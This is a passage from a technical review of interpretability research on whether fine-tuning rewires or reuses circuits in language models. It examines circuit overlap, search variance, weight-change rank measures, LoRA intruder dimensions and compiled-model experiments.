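Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that fine-tuning mainly rewires circuits, whereas earlier work had found that it only adds components. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples, and linear functions. They also tested addition and subtraction in GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B.

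They searched for the circuit before training and at ten checkpoints during it. They used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG, and kept the top 5% of edges each time. Edges changed two to three times as much as components, by this measure:

Change rate = (1/n) × Σ over t of (elements that change between checkpoints t and t + 1) / (elements in the initial circuit)

The sum counts an edge twice if it leaves the circuit and later returns, even though the two changes cancel out in the final circuit. Suppose a circuit has 100 edges, and at each of ten steps ten edges leave and ten others enter. The last circuit is identical to the first if the same edges are swapped in and out each time, but it has none of the original edges if each step permanently removes ten more of them. The change rate is 20% either way.

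Edges may change more than components because a component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its edges does. This is a more likely explanation than double counting, which applies to components too and so doesn't explain the difference on its own. Pythia-1.4B has 408 heads and MLP blocks and, by the count in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 80,581 edges. Keeping 5% leaves about 4,000 edges, or about ten per component. Small changes in edge scores near the cutoff could move many edges in and out of the circuit while hardly affecting the list of components. A ratio of two or three is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning works mainly through connections.

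At least part of the change seems to come from training, because the number of changes falls as accuracy levels off. Wang and colleagues also compared the first and last circuits directly, which avoids double counting, and found that the added and deleted edges were concentrated in the middle layers. The change rate may exaggerate the rewiring, but that exaggeration cannot explain all of the disagreement with the box-tracking study.

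The studies' designs explain more of the difference. Prakash and colleagues compared only heads, so they could not have seen new connections between the same heads. They also allowed the circuit to grow, and their fine-tuned circuit had more than twice as many heads as the original. The other design fixed the circuit at 5% of edges, so any edge that entered had to replace another.

The tasks differ as well. Llama-7B could already track boxes fairly well, and its arithmetic fine-tuning data contained no boxes. Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B solved 18% of the addition and subtraction problems with numbers up to 300 and 16% of the sequences. LoRA training raised these scores to as much as 81% and 93%. A model that mostly fails at a task has less of a working circuit to preserve. Wang and colleagues found circuits with a faithfulness above 70% before training, but they measured faithfulness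 against the model's own outputs, including its wrong answers, so a high score doesn't show that the model could do the task.

The difference in tasks could well explain some real rewiring, but the studies also differ in search method, unit and rule for setting circuit size, and we can't say how much each contributes. A fairer test would vary only the starting ability. Before fine-tuning, Pythia-1.4B solved 47% of addition and subtraction problems with numbers up to 100, but only 10% with numbers up to 500. If starting ability matters, fine-tuning should change fewer edges for the smaller numbers, after accounting for noise in the search.

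### A circuit with 90% of the parts and none of the function

Overlap between two circuits may also be a poor guide to whether either of them works. Hanna and colleagues used the single-gradient version of edge attribution patching to search for two circuits that researchers had worked out by hand in GPT-2 small. For each task, they looked at the smallest circuit that contained at least 90% of the known components. Its faithfulness was 0% on name completion and 51% on a task that requires a year later than a given one.

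A faithfulness score of 1 matches the full model's performance, and a score of 0 matches its performance on corrupted prompts. The name-completion circuit preserved none of the preference for the right name, even though it contained nearly all the right components.

Missing a single edge can make a circuit much less faithful, even when its overlap with a reference circuit is relatively high. In a subject-verb agreement task, the edge from the input to the first MLP block was essential, but edge attribution patching (EAP) tended to miss it. At around 250 edges, the EAP circuit overlapped more with the activation patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but it was much less faithful. Jaccard overlap counts every edge equally, regardless of importance. Hanna and colleagues suggest weighting edges by importance, which would require researchers to publish a score for every edge.

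They then compared circuits for different tasks by running each circuit on the other tasks. Across all pairs, faithfulness correlated with component overlap at 0.86 and with edge overlap at 0.83. These correlations are strong, but much of their strength comes from the extremes, where nearly identical circuits work on each other's tasks and nearly separate ones do not.

Mid-range overlap was a poor predictor of whether one task's circuit would work on another task. The circuits for naming a capital's country and naming a word's category (such as "gems" for diamonds) had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict this difference. Two variants of the later-number task had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each variant's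 circuit worked well on the other variant.

Hanna and colleagues also tried containment, because it is not symmetric. It correctly showed that the large category circuit covers many of the others, but it overestimated the similarity of other pairs. A moderate overlap therefore should not decide whether fine-tuning reused or replaced a circuit. One can instead run the old circuit in the new model and the new circuit in the old model, as Prakash and colleagues did.

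### The search method can matter more than the task

Li and Subramani compared circuits across six tasks in several models, and their results give two reference points for component overlap. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.23 between circuits found for the same task with two different methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching. It was 0.56 between circuits found for different tasks with EAP-IG alone. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did.

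One reason is that EAP-IG's circuits share MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of these circuits. The two methods also ranked the components differently, with an average correlation of only 0.36 between their rankings on the same example. At the level of neurons, the two methods' circuits for one task had an overlap of 0.16, and circuits for different tasks shared almost nothing, apart from those for the two sets of science questions.

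Finding the old and new circuits with different methods can lower their overlap. Li and Subramani got an overlap of 0.23 between circuits found with different methods, without any fine-tuning. A researcher who takes the old circuit from a publication and uses another method to find the new one could mistake a score like that for replacement. Li and Subramani also found an overlap of 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits that solve different problems, which could be mistaken for substantial reuse. Random circuits of this size would have an overlap of about 0.05, so a test against chance would count both results as highly significant.

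### What would the same search find twice?

Even with the same method, one search in each model is not enough, because a second search in an unchanged model can give a different circuit. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) measured this variation in GPT-2 and Pythia models of different sizes. They drew four separate samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for a task, searched for a circuit with each sample, and calculated the Jaccard overlap for all six pairs of circuits. A variant of EAP-IG that tracks how much each activation changes at every step gave overlaps at least as high as EAP-IG's, so part of the instability comes from the method.

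The wording of the prompts had a stronger effect. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups by template, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but almost not at all between groups. If the mix of templates differs between the prompts used before and after fine-tuning, the circuit will appear to change even if the model doesn't.

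A before-and-after overlap therefore needs a baseline from repeated searches. One can draw several samples of prompts, search with each sample in both models, and compare

Excess change = average overlap between searches in the same model − average overlap between the two models

Suppose the circuits found in the base and fine-tuned models have an overlap of 0.45. If circuits from repeated searches within the same model have an overlap of 0.90, fine-tuning has probably changed the circuit a lot. If they have an overlap of 0.50, almost all of the apparent change could be noise. All searches should use samples of the same size, and each comparison, whether within one model or between the two, should use searches run on different samples.

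The baseline has to include the fine-tuned model because its circuit may be more or less stable than the old one. For this reason, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested both Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version, along with GPT-2 small. They resampled each dataset 100 times and reran the whole circuit search each time. The results varied widely under nearly every change they tried, including new prompts from the same source and different ways of averaging the scores. In GPT-2 small, an edge's measured effect varied widely between prompts even when they calculated it exactly, so better approximations cannot remove all of the noise.

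Wang and colleagues did part of this work for the arithmetic circuits. They altered between 10% and 90% of the problems, searched for the circuit again in the same model, and measured its edge overlap with the original. Circuits were more stable in the base and fine-tuned models than in a randomly initialised one. Wang and colleagues used this to argue that the circuits were meaningful, but the same overlaps could also have served as a baseline for the changes between checkpoints.

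Even when overlap is lower than noise would explain, the computation may still be the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence of words, then its beginning again, and has to continue it. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues searched for circuits three times for each of several word groups, ranging from common to rare. Edges found for only one group also helped with the others, although the circuits had looked specialised for word frequency. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

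They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule. In those six models, the circuits differed in structure and failed to transfer. An overlap measure combined with a transfer test can therefore distinguish a replaced circuit from another version of the same one, at least in small models.

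The result may not hold when more than the prompts vary. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also varies the search objective, type of ablation, metric and circuit size. Its circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, with an instability score of 0.27 against 0.42, but they differed considerably in function. Two circuits with low overlap are therefore not always two views of one mechanism.

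Repeated searches take a lot of compute, which may be why they are uncommon. The extraction for the copying study took about 736 GPU-hours, with only three searches per condition. Keeping the edges that appear in most runs, as the study recommends, gives a more stable circuit to compare but does not reduce the compute needed for the runs.

### When is a head new?

Some studies call a head new, or "emergent", if it appears in the later circuit but not in the earlier one. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) uses this definition to study models trained to reason at length. In models that learned from a stronger model's reasoning, about two-thirds of the heads and all of the MLP blocks in the base model's circuit remained, and many new heads joined them. Park and colleagues conclude that training adds specialised heads to the existing circuit.

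Park and colleagues' definition would count a head as new if it rose from just below the cutoff to just above it during training. Their two searches also used different comparisons. For the base model, the clean prompt contained the base model's answer and the corrupted prompt the reasoning model's answer. For the reasoning model, they reversed the two. The circuits could therefore differ even if training had changed nothing.

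Ablation provides a partial check. The table shows the percentage of questions two of the reasoning models answered correctly on two mathematics competitions (AIME and AMC) and a set of science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | New heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Heads only in the base circuit | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
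| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | New heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Heads only in the base circuit | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

In the smaller model, removing the new heads lowered every score. But removing heads that had supposedly left the circuit did more damage on GPQA and AMC, so the model was still using some of them. In the larger model, removing the new heads raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0 to 53.3. Each AIME has only 30 questions, so this rise is four questions and the smaller model's drop is one. These results don't establish that the new heads are responsible for the new ability.

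The evidence is stronger for a separate model that Park and colleagues trained on worked solutions. Removing about ten of its new heads reduced the scores sharply, often almost to zero. The trained model therefore needs those heads, but they could have been just as necessary before training. Showing that a head's function is new would also require ablating it in the base model and finding little effect.

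Comparisons between features can produce false positives in the same way. Features often come from a separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists duplicated features, split features and instability across random seeds among the problems with sparse autoencoders. If one feature splits into two when a second autoencoder is trained, a simple comparison will show one lost feature and two new ones, even if the model hasn't changed.

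Using the same features for both models avoids this problem, but the problem of cutoffs remains. In Friedman and Song's fact-editing experiments, most of the apparently new features disappeared once prompts about other facts served as a baseline. Prompts that the training should not affect can therefore provide a baseline for features, as repeated searches do for heads and edges.

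## What does the rank of the weight change show?

Unlike the tests so far, measuring the rank of the weight change (the number of independent directions it uses) doesn't require running the model on chosen inputs. The reasoning is that a low-rank change suggests fine-tuning adjusted an old mechanism, while a high-rank change suggests it created a new one. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) describes a similar expectation that post-training might make only a small, structured change to an assistant's weights if it mostly teaches a style of answering.

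### Five answers for one matrix

A matrix acts on its input in independent steps, each of which measures the input along one direction, multiplies the result by a singular value and writes it along another direction. These directions are the matrix's singular vectors, and its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. Full fine-tuning leaves almost none of the weight change's singular values at exactly zero, so the change usually has the highest possible rank. Researchers therefore use measures that don't depend on singular values being exactly zero.

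Let σ₁, σ₂, … be the matrix's singular values, from largest to smallest. Let pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ², the share of the matrix's "energy" in direction i, and let qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ. The last column gives the value of each measure for a matrix with 100 singular values, one equal to 10 and the rest equal to 1.

| Measure | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Number of singular values that are at least 1% of σ₁ | 100 |
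| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ) | 88 |
| 90% energy rank | Smallest k for which p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.9 | 81 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 3.9 |
| Stable rank | Σ σᵢ² / σ₁² | 2.0 |

The matrix has one strong direction and many weak ones. The first three measures mostly count the weak directions, while the last two depend mostly on the strong one. None of them depends on the size of the change, so multiplying every entry by 1,000 would leave all five results the same.

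### Two small counterexamples

Suppose one row of the letter counter's key matrix sets the attention score of each token, with one column each for the marker, "a", "b" and "c". Re-aiming the head from "a" to "b" then takes this change:

Old row: [20, 20, 0, 0]

New row: [20, 0, 20, 0]

Change: [0, −20, 20, 0]

A token with a score of 20 gets about 485 million times as much attention as a token with a score of 0, so the head now ignores "a". If the rest of the matrix stays the same, the change has a single nonzero row, so its rank and every other measure in the table are 1. The change ended the old computation even though it has the lowest rank any change can have.

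For the opposite case, let W be the 4-by-4 identity matrix, which copies its input, and let the weight change be 0.1 times the identity. All four singular values of the change are 0.1, so its rank and stable rank are both 4, the maximum. Yet the new matrix still copies its input, only scaled by 1.1. If the letter counter's head output grew by 10% in this way and the MLP block stayed the same, the model would miscount five "a"s as about 4.5, but it would still be using its old mechanism.

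A high-rank weight change can have no effect. Attention scores depend on the product of a head's query and key matrices, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every score the same, even though the change to each matrix has the same rank as the matrix itself.

### How high does noise score?

In real models, a rank also needs a reference point. Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of two small language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on instructions, Wikipedia articles, Python code, or Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled. For each model, all runs used about the same number of training tokens.

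Altaf also trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model on pairs of answers with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better answer in each pair. In a control run, Altaf used the same pairs but swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of them. The noise baseline was the difference between two random initialisations of the same model.

The table gives the results for Qwen as percentages of the maximum rank, averaged over 168 matrices.

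| Matrix | Threshold count | Entropy effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change from instructions | 97.3 | 81.6 | 54.1 | 38.1 | 9.7 |
| Change from Wikipedia | 97.2 | 81.0 | 53.1 | 36.5 | 9.3 |
| Change from code | 97.5 | 81.7 | 54.3 | 37.4 | 9.4 |
| Change from scrambled text | 94.1 | 74.5 | 44.0 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Change from preferences | 96.6 | 81.0 | 53.6 | 29.5 | 5.3 |
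| Change from half-swapped preferences | 96.7 | 81.1 | 53.7 | 30.4 | 5.5 |
| Noise | 99.6 | 92.8 | 71.6 | 75.4 | 43.6 |
| Base model's own weights | 97.6 | 84.6 | 59.0 | 53.7 | 17.8 |

The weight change from fine-tuning on instructions has 97% of full rank by threshold count, which makes it look almost like noise. But its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The threshold is also arbitrary, and counting only singular values above 10% of the largest gives 79% of full rank for the instruction change and 96% for noise.

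The shape of a matrix also matters. For a random matrix with m rows and n columns, the stable rank is close to

mn / (√m + √n)²

This is 25% of the maximum for Qwen's square query matrices and 53% for its much narrower value matrices. After instruction tuning, the stable rank averaged about 30 in both types of matrix, which is 3.2% of the query matrices' maximum of 896 and 25.1% of the value matrices' maximum of 128.

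A stable rank below that of random noise proves little, because the base model's own weights also fall below it, as does the difference between two unrelated trained models. Altaf discovered the second case by accident, when the main published version of the OLMo 2 1B base model turned out not to be the parent of the instruction-tuned version. Their weights had a cosine similarity of 0.00, but the difference between them had a stable rank of 7.7%, compared with 8.0% for the difference between the instruction-tuned version and what appears to be its real parent. Anyone who compares weights should first check that the second model descends from the first.

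### Training that teaches almost nothing

The two preference runs are the most useful control for forecasting. On new pairs, the model trained on real preferences favoured the better answer 65% of the time, while the control did so 51% of the time, which is about chance. Their weight changes were nevertheless almost the same size and had nearly the same stable rank, so rank could not distinguish the model that had learned the preferences from the one that had not. Even the strongest directions overlapped about as much between these two runs (0.27, where 1 means identical) as between two runs on real preferences (0.28). Half of the pairs were the same in both runs and the model learned the preferences only weakly, so stronger training might make the weight changes easier to tell apart.

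Fine-tuning on scrambled text produced the most concentrated weight change in both models, even though there is little to learn from such text beyond which words are common. In SmolLM2, one direction held 21% of the change's energy. Altaf tested whether the change mainly pushed the model towards frequent words, but other runs showed the same tendency, so the result remains unexplained. A low stable rank therefore does not show that training made a neat adjustment to an existing skill.

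Rounding can also make the rank of a weight change look higher than it is. Released models often store weights in bf16, a number format with only 8 significant bits. In the later training stages of OLMo 2 1B, 39% of the entries in the weight change are exactly zero for preference training and 52% for reinforcement learning. The threshold count is above 90% of full rank in both stages, but only 13% and 3% of the singular values, respectively, are larger than simulated rounding errors could produce. Much of the apparent rank may therefore come from rounding error.

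### Same singular values, different model

Altaf's most direct test kept the singular values and changed the directions. It challenged *Timber* (2025), which found almost no change in the entropy effective rank of the full weight matrices after post-training and took this as a sign that post-training is superficial.

In Qwen3-0.6B, post-training changed that rank by only 0.13%. Adding random noise of the same size to the base model changed it by only 0.50%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. Altaf then tested a weight change with exactly the same singular values as the real one but random directions, and accuracy was 5.8%. The actual post-trained model scores 64.5% in its own chat format.

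All five measures depend only on the singular values, so they are identical for the change that produced the assistant and the change that broke the model. The experiment covers only one model and one kind of problem, but one such pair of changes is enough to show that rank alone can't identify the mechanism.

Neither type of measure gives the number of directions the model needs. Altaf removed the weakest 17% of directions from the real change, using the entropy effective rank as the cutoff, and found no measurable effect on 300 mathematics problems. Using stable rank as the cutoff removed 59% of the energy and lowered the score by 4.2 percentage points. Entropy effective rank therefore counts many directions that make no difference to this task, while stable rank leaves out some that do.

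### One fact or ten

In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a transformer with 31 million parameters on invented facts about 120,000 subjects, so they controlled exactly what the model had to learn. They then used full fine-tuning to change some of the facts, and measured the rank of each weight change by counting how many of 256 possible directions were needed to capture 95% of it.

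Changing one fact took fewer than 40 directions. This is low compared with noise, since the random matrices in Altaf's Qwen experiment needed 72% of their directions to capture 90% of the energy. Changing ten facts took far more directions, as did making the model give the same answer for one attribute of every subject. Ten edits are the same kind of task as one, so the increase probably reflects how much the model had to change and is weak evidence of a new mechanism.

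For the larger edits, training fewer of the model's six blocks reduced the rank, in some cases tenfold, and the model still learned the ten new facts. Iofinova and Alistarh suggest that when more blocks are trained, the changes spread out and perhaps slightly overfit the unrelated facts in the training data. They also found that the rank under full fine-tuning poorly predicted the rank that LoRA needs. For example, a LoRA of rank 32 was enough to make ten identical edits.

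LoRA caps the rank by design, so a low rank after LoRA training mostly reflects the chosen setting. The cap also applies to each matrix separately, so small changes in many layers could together build a new circuit. Comparing a LoRA model with a fully fine-tuned one by rank therefore reveals little about reuse. In the entity-tracking study, the old heads preserved almost the same share of accuracy in both kinds of model.

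### New directions under LoRA

Looking at directions as well as singular values seems more promising. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the singular vectors of whole weight matrices before and after training. They call a singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix an intruder dimension if it resembles none of the base matrix's singular vectors xᵢ:

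maxᵢ cos(y, xᵢ) < ε

where ε is a chosen threshold. Among the ten strongest singular vectors of each matrix, LoRA often produced intruders, while full fine-tuning almost never did. *VeFA* (2025), which proposes an alternative to LoRA, also found intruders across several language tasks, in numbers that varied by layer and type of matrix.

An intruder can consist entirely of old directions, so finding one does not by itself show that fine-tuning created a new mechanism. For example, an equal mixture of five old singular vectors has a cosine of 0.45 with each of them, so it counts as an intruder at a threshold of 0.5.

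Intruders may also contribute little to the new task. Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled the top intruder in each matrix by a factor λ and left everything else unchanged. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, λ = 0.3 reduced test accuracy by 0.1% and undid a third of the damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's other abilities. Most of these intruders' strength was therefore unnecessary for the mathematics, although the remaining 30% may have mattered.

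Later work explains much of the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning by how concentrated the change is. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, multiplied trained LoRA changes by a factor s and predicted when the first intruder would appear:

s* = θ / (γσ₁(BA))

Here θ is a critical strength calculated from the base matrix's singular values, γ is LoRA's scaling factor, and σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the LoRA product. The prediction was within a factor of two in 82% of 9,840 tests. Using each LoRA model's median threshold for all its layers did equally well, but that median is available only after running the tests. The formula also distinguished layers with intruders from those without, with an average AUC of 0.89 (0.5 would be chance).

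In the two models that Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned, the weight change was spread over roughly 345 directions in one and 385 in the other, and its strongest new direction was 100 to 200 times too weak to become an intruder. An artificial change concentrated in a random direction always produced intruders once it was strong enough, but one aligned with the base matrix's strongest directions never did.

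The number of intruders can also change a lot when the task does not. With the same training recipe and a LoRA rank of 256, 91% of the layers in Mistral-7B had intruders, while no layers in OLMo-2-7B did. Halving the learning rate reduced Mistral's share to 27%, while its score on school mathematics rose from 64.6% to 68.8%. A forecaster who treated every intruder as a sign of replacement would have to change the forecast for Mistral just because the learning rate changed.

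Full fine-tuning can also produce intruders. In *Beyond LoRA*, Cadenhead, McGee and colleagues (2026) found that full fine-tuning of an image model produced some of the highest counts among the methods they compared. The counts also did not consistently track how well the models generalised.

### Can a low-rank change reroute a circuit?

Senthil Kumar's condensation experiments, which train LoRA adapters while removing edges, show that a low-rank weight change can make a discovered circuit much smaller. Across four tasks and eight models, the final circuits were on average 8.1 times smaller than those EAP-IG found in the original models at comparable accuracy, and they were smaller in 30 of 32 settings. The same search with frozen weights gave circuits 7.4 times larger on average than the condensed ones, so most of the reduction came from changing the weights.

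A low-rank change can therefore greatly reduce the number of edges a task needs, with little change in behaviour. It is less clear whether the adapters rerouted the computation. The larger circuits found in the original models contained a median of 100% of the condensed circuits' edges, compared with 8% of the edges in random sets of the same size. In GPT-2 small's name task, 17 of the 24 remaining heads had roles in the circuit that Wang and colleagues described.

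Senthil Kumar also swapped the variable carried by the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. The answer changed as predicted in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit and 64.5% in the original model. These results are consistent with fine-tuning having strengthened part of an existing circuit until the rest was no longer needed. But the adapter also changed weights inside the components, which counting edges cannot detect, so the computation along the old edges may have changed too. Only the name task had a published circuit to compare with.

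The reduction also depended on what the adapters were trained to do. Without edge removal, adapters trained to reproduce the original model's outputs left the task's importance spread over about as many edges as before. Ordinary LoRA training on the task produced circuits about half the original size. Both used low-rank adapters, so knowing only that the adapter was low-rank would not have been enough to distinguish these outcomes.

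### Using only the known circuit's matrices

An average over the whole model mixes a few relevant matrices with hundreds of others. When the circuit is known, we can look only at its matrices. In the letter counter, these are the head's query, key, value and output matrices and the weights of the MLP block.

If the weight change has rank zero in every matrix of the old circuit, the circuit's weights are intact. But intact weights don't establish reuse, as we saw with the old head in the letter counter that gained a new head.

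If the weight change is not zero, its rank roughly indicates how many directions need explaining. For the re-aimed head there is only one, and it is easy to interpret because it lowers the score for "a" and raises the score for "b". For attention scores, it is better to examine the change in the product of the query and key matrices, which leaves out changes that cancel each other.

A simple comparison of outputs separates the two small examples where rank fails. Let the columns of X be inputs that the component receives on the task, and treat each output matrix as one long list of numbers:

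Output similarity = cos( WX, (W + ΔW)X )

If X contains each of the four possible inputs once, the similarity is 1 for the rescaled identity matrix and 0.5 for the re-aimed row. The measure holds the component's inputs fixed, so it misses changes earlier in the model. It also doesn't test whether any later part of the model uses the component's output.

The circuit's matrices still need the same controls as the whole model: noise of the same shape, a second training run and a run on unrelated data. In Altaf's experiments, the training data affected the directions of the change more than its rank. In SmolLM2, the strongest directions overlapped by 0.34 to 0.51 between two runs on the same kind of data, but only 0.12 to 0.13 between runs on instructions, Wikipedia and code. For the letter counter's weights, predicting that the key matrix will shift from "a" towards "b" would therefore be more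 informative than predicting a change of rank one.

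## Is a circuit replaced if it lies unused but can be recovered?

Fine-tuning can leave a circuit's weights unchanged while the rest of the model stops using them. For example, in the letter counter that gained a new head, ablating the old head changes no answers, which suggests that fine-tuning replaced it. But restoring the MLP block's old input weights would immediately bring back the count of "a". So whether the fine-tuned model uses the old circuit is a separate question from whether the circuit is still there.

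The old behaviour is not a reliable sign of either. With the added constant, the letter counter no longer outputs the number of "a"s, but it still relies on the old circuit for every answer. If removing the constant brought back the old answers, it would be wrong to conclude that the circuit had been unused.

The main published study that fine-tunes compiled models is by Jain and colleagues. They conclude that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a wrapper. They define a model as having a capability if a linear layer, trained on the output of some block, can produce the right answer for every input in the relevant domain. By this definition, the letter counter with a new head can still count "a", although it never uses the count. Their conclusion is therefore more about whether a capability is present than whether the model uses it.

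### From "a" to "b" in a compiled model

Their compiled model counts "a" in strings drawn from nine letters. Its many zero weights made training unstable, so they first added a little random noise. They then trained it for 10,000 steps to count "b", with learning rates (which set the size of each update) from 0.0001 to 0.1.

In some runs, they gave a chosen share of the training strings a fixed number more "b"s than "a"s. This correlation lets a model get the count of "b" by adding a constant to its count of "a". The table shows runs in which none or all of the training strings had the correlation.

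| Learning rate | Strings with the correlation | "b" correct on ordinary strings | "b" correct on correlated strings | Attention after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | None | 27.2% | 1.2% | Still on "a" |
| 0.001 | All | 2.2% | 94.3% | Still on "a" |
| 0.01 | None | 98.8% | 96.3% | On "b" and "a" |
| 0.01 | All | 0.2% | 98.3% | Still on "a" |
| 0.1 | None | 100% | 100% | Old pattern distorted |
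| 0.1 | All | 0.7% | 100% | Still on "a" |

When every training string had the correlation, the model solved correlated strings but failed almost all others, and it kept attending to "a" at every learning rate. This is what a wrapper would produce. The old attention pattern changed only when the learning rate was at least 0.01 and some training strings lacked the correlation. At a learning rate of 0.01, the model attended less to "b" when more training strings had the correlation.

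In the first row, the model got only 27.2% of ordinary strings right. It had not learned to count "b", so although the old circuit seems to have survived here too, the run provides little evidence about how fine-tuning builds a new ability. Anyone scoring forecasts should first check that fine-tuning succeeded, or they will count a forecast of reuse as correct when training failed.

Attention maps are also hard to interpret when a head attends to both letters, because the head can keep attending to "a" without preserving the count of "a". If the head in the letter counter attended equally to the marker, every "a" and every "b", it would output 1/6 for "bacbab". The MLP block could compute from that number that the two letters occur five times in total, but not how often each occurs.

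A second compiled model shows how much the learning rate matters. Its first block sorts the letters of a string, and its last block reads off the letter at a given rank. Jain and colleagues trained it to report a different rank. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the sorting step survived, the reading step changed, and the model got 91.1% of ordinary strings right. At 0.1, training disrupted the sorting step, yet accuracy on ordinary strings was 99.3%. Higher accuracy on these strings therefore did not mean that more of the original program had survived. On strings with a planted correlation, accuracy was 34.5% for the model trained at 0.1 and 82.6% for the one trained at 0.0001, so the solution learned at the higher rate was less general.

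### A model that learned to count

The compiled counter receives only a string, with no instruction about which letter to count, so once it answers with the number of "b"s, it can't answer with the number of "a"s. To avoid this conflict, and to study abilities that come from training, Jain and colleagues also pretrained a transformer with about 3 million parameters on strings from an artificial grammar. Each prompt names a task and a letter, so the same model can count either letter.

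During pretraining, "b" was the letter to count in 0.1%, 10% or 30% of cases. Fine-tuning then trained the model to count only "b", at a learning rate one tenth ("medium") or one hundredth ("small") of the pretraining average. In the planted correlation, "b" occurred one more time than "a".

The wrapper pattern appeared again. In one version, pretraining had rarely asked for "b", every fine-tuning string had the correlation, and the learning rate was medium. The fine-tuned model got every correlated string right and every other string wrong. Its accuracy at counting "a" fell from 100% to 17.5%. Pruning, probing and further training can each help show whether the model still had the ability to count "a".

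### Recovery by deletion

If w is a weight and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to it, setting w to zero changes the loss by roughly

Change in loss ≈ −w × g

Jain and colleagues calculated the loss on the old task and zeroed the weights or neurons with the largest w × g, since deleting these should help the old task most. After fine-tuning at the small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons raised accuracy on "a" and lowered it on "b". In the compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on "a" by more than 60 percentage points.

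The method searches for deletions that help the old task, so some improvement is almost guaranteed. The size of the improvement is still informative, because deleting one weight is very unlikely to create a counting circuit. In the compiled model, the selection rule was the same in every run, but the large gain appeared only after fine-tuning on correlated strings. The pruned model also still gave a range of answers, so it had not improved by always guessing a common count.

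A better control would apply the same pruning to a model that had never learned to count "a". It would also help to choose the neurons using one set of strings and measure accuracy on another. Even then, if pruning failed to recover the circuit, that would not show that the circuit is gone. In the letter counter with a new head, the old head is intact, but pruning cannot restore the MLP block's old input weights.

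### Present, but is it used?

A linear probe is a single layer trained to read a quantity from a model's internal state. Jain and colleagues trained one on the output of each block, at the position where the model gives its answer. In most of their fine-tuned models, the probes recovered the count of "a" about as well as in the base model. The probes did clearly worse when pretraining had rarely asked for "b" and fine-tuning used the medium rate.

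The test strings did not have the planted correlation. If they had, a probe could have recovered the number of "a"s from a model that counted only "b"s, by subtracting 1 from that count. A further control would be to probe an untrained network, because a head that spreads its attention evenly passes on the share of each letter in the string, which might be enough for a rough count.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the rest of the model may not use it. For example, the letter counter with a new head does not use the old head's output.

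One of the study's experiments gives better evidence that a working circuit survived, because it tests the fine-tuned model without further training or editing. Jain and colleagues pretrained a model with three markers that all meant "count". One appeared with every letter, and the other two only with "a". They then used the first marker to fine-tune the model on counting "b". The fine-tuned model failed to count "a" when given that marker, but it counted "a" perfectly with either of the other two if "b" had been common enough in pretraining.

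In those models, the circuit for "a" must still have been intact and connected to the output. Fine-tuning changed which prompts activate it. Whether a model uses a circuit can depend on the prompt. An ablation test run only on the fine-tuning prompts would have missed this circuit.

### Training back on the old task

The last test is reverse fine-tuning, which means training the fine-tuned model on the old task again and counting the steps until it recovers. The number of steps means little without a control, since many models could learn to count "a" eventually. Jain and colleagues used a model that had learned to count "b" in pretraining and then trained it to count "a". The result can be expressed as a saving:

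Saving = 1 − (steps to recover) / (steps the control needs)

| Model | Steps to count "a" well | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining often asked for "b" | 100 to 1,000 | 0.78 to 0.98 |
| Pretraining rarely asked for "b" | About 3,000 | 0.33 |
| Control | About 4,500 | 0 |

The control reached perfect accuracy only at the medium learning rate, while the fine-tuned models also recovered at the small one. The fine-tuned models recovered quickly even after being trained to give the number of "b"s when asked for the number of "a"s.

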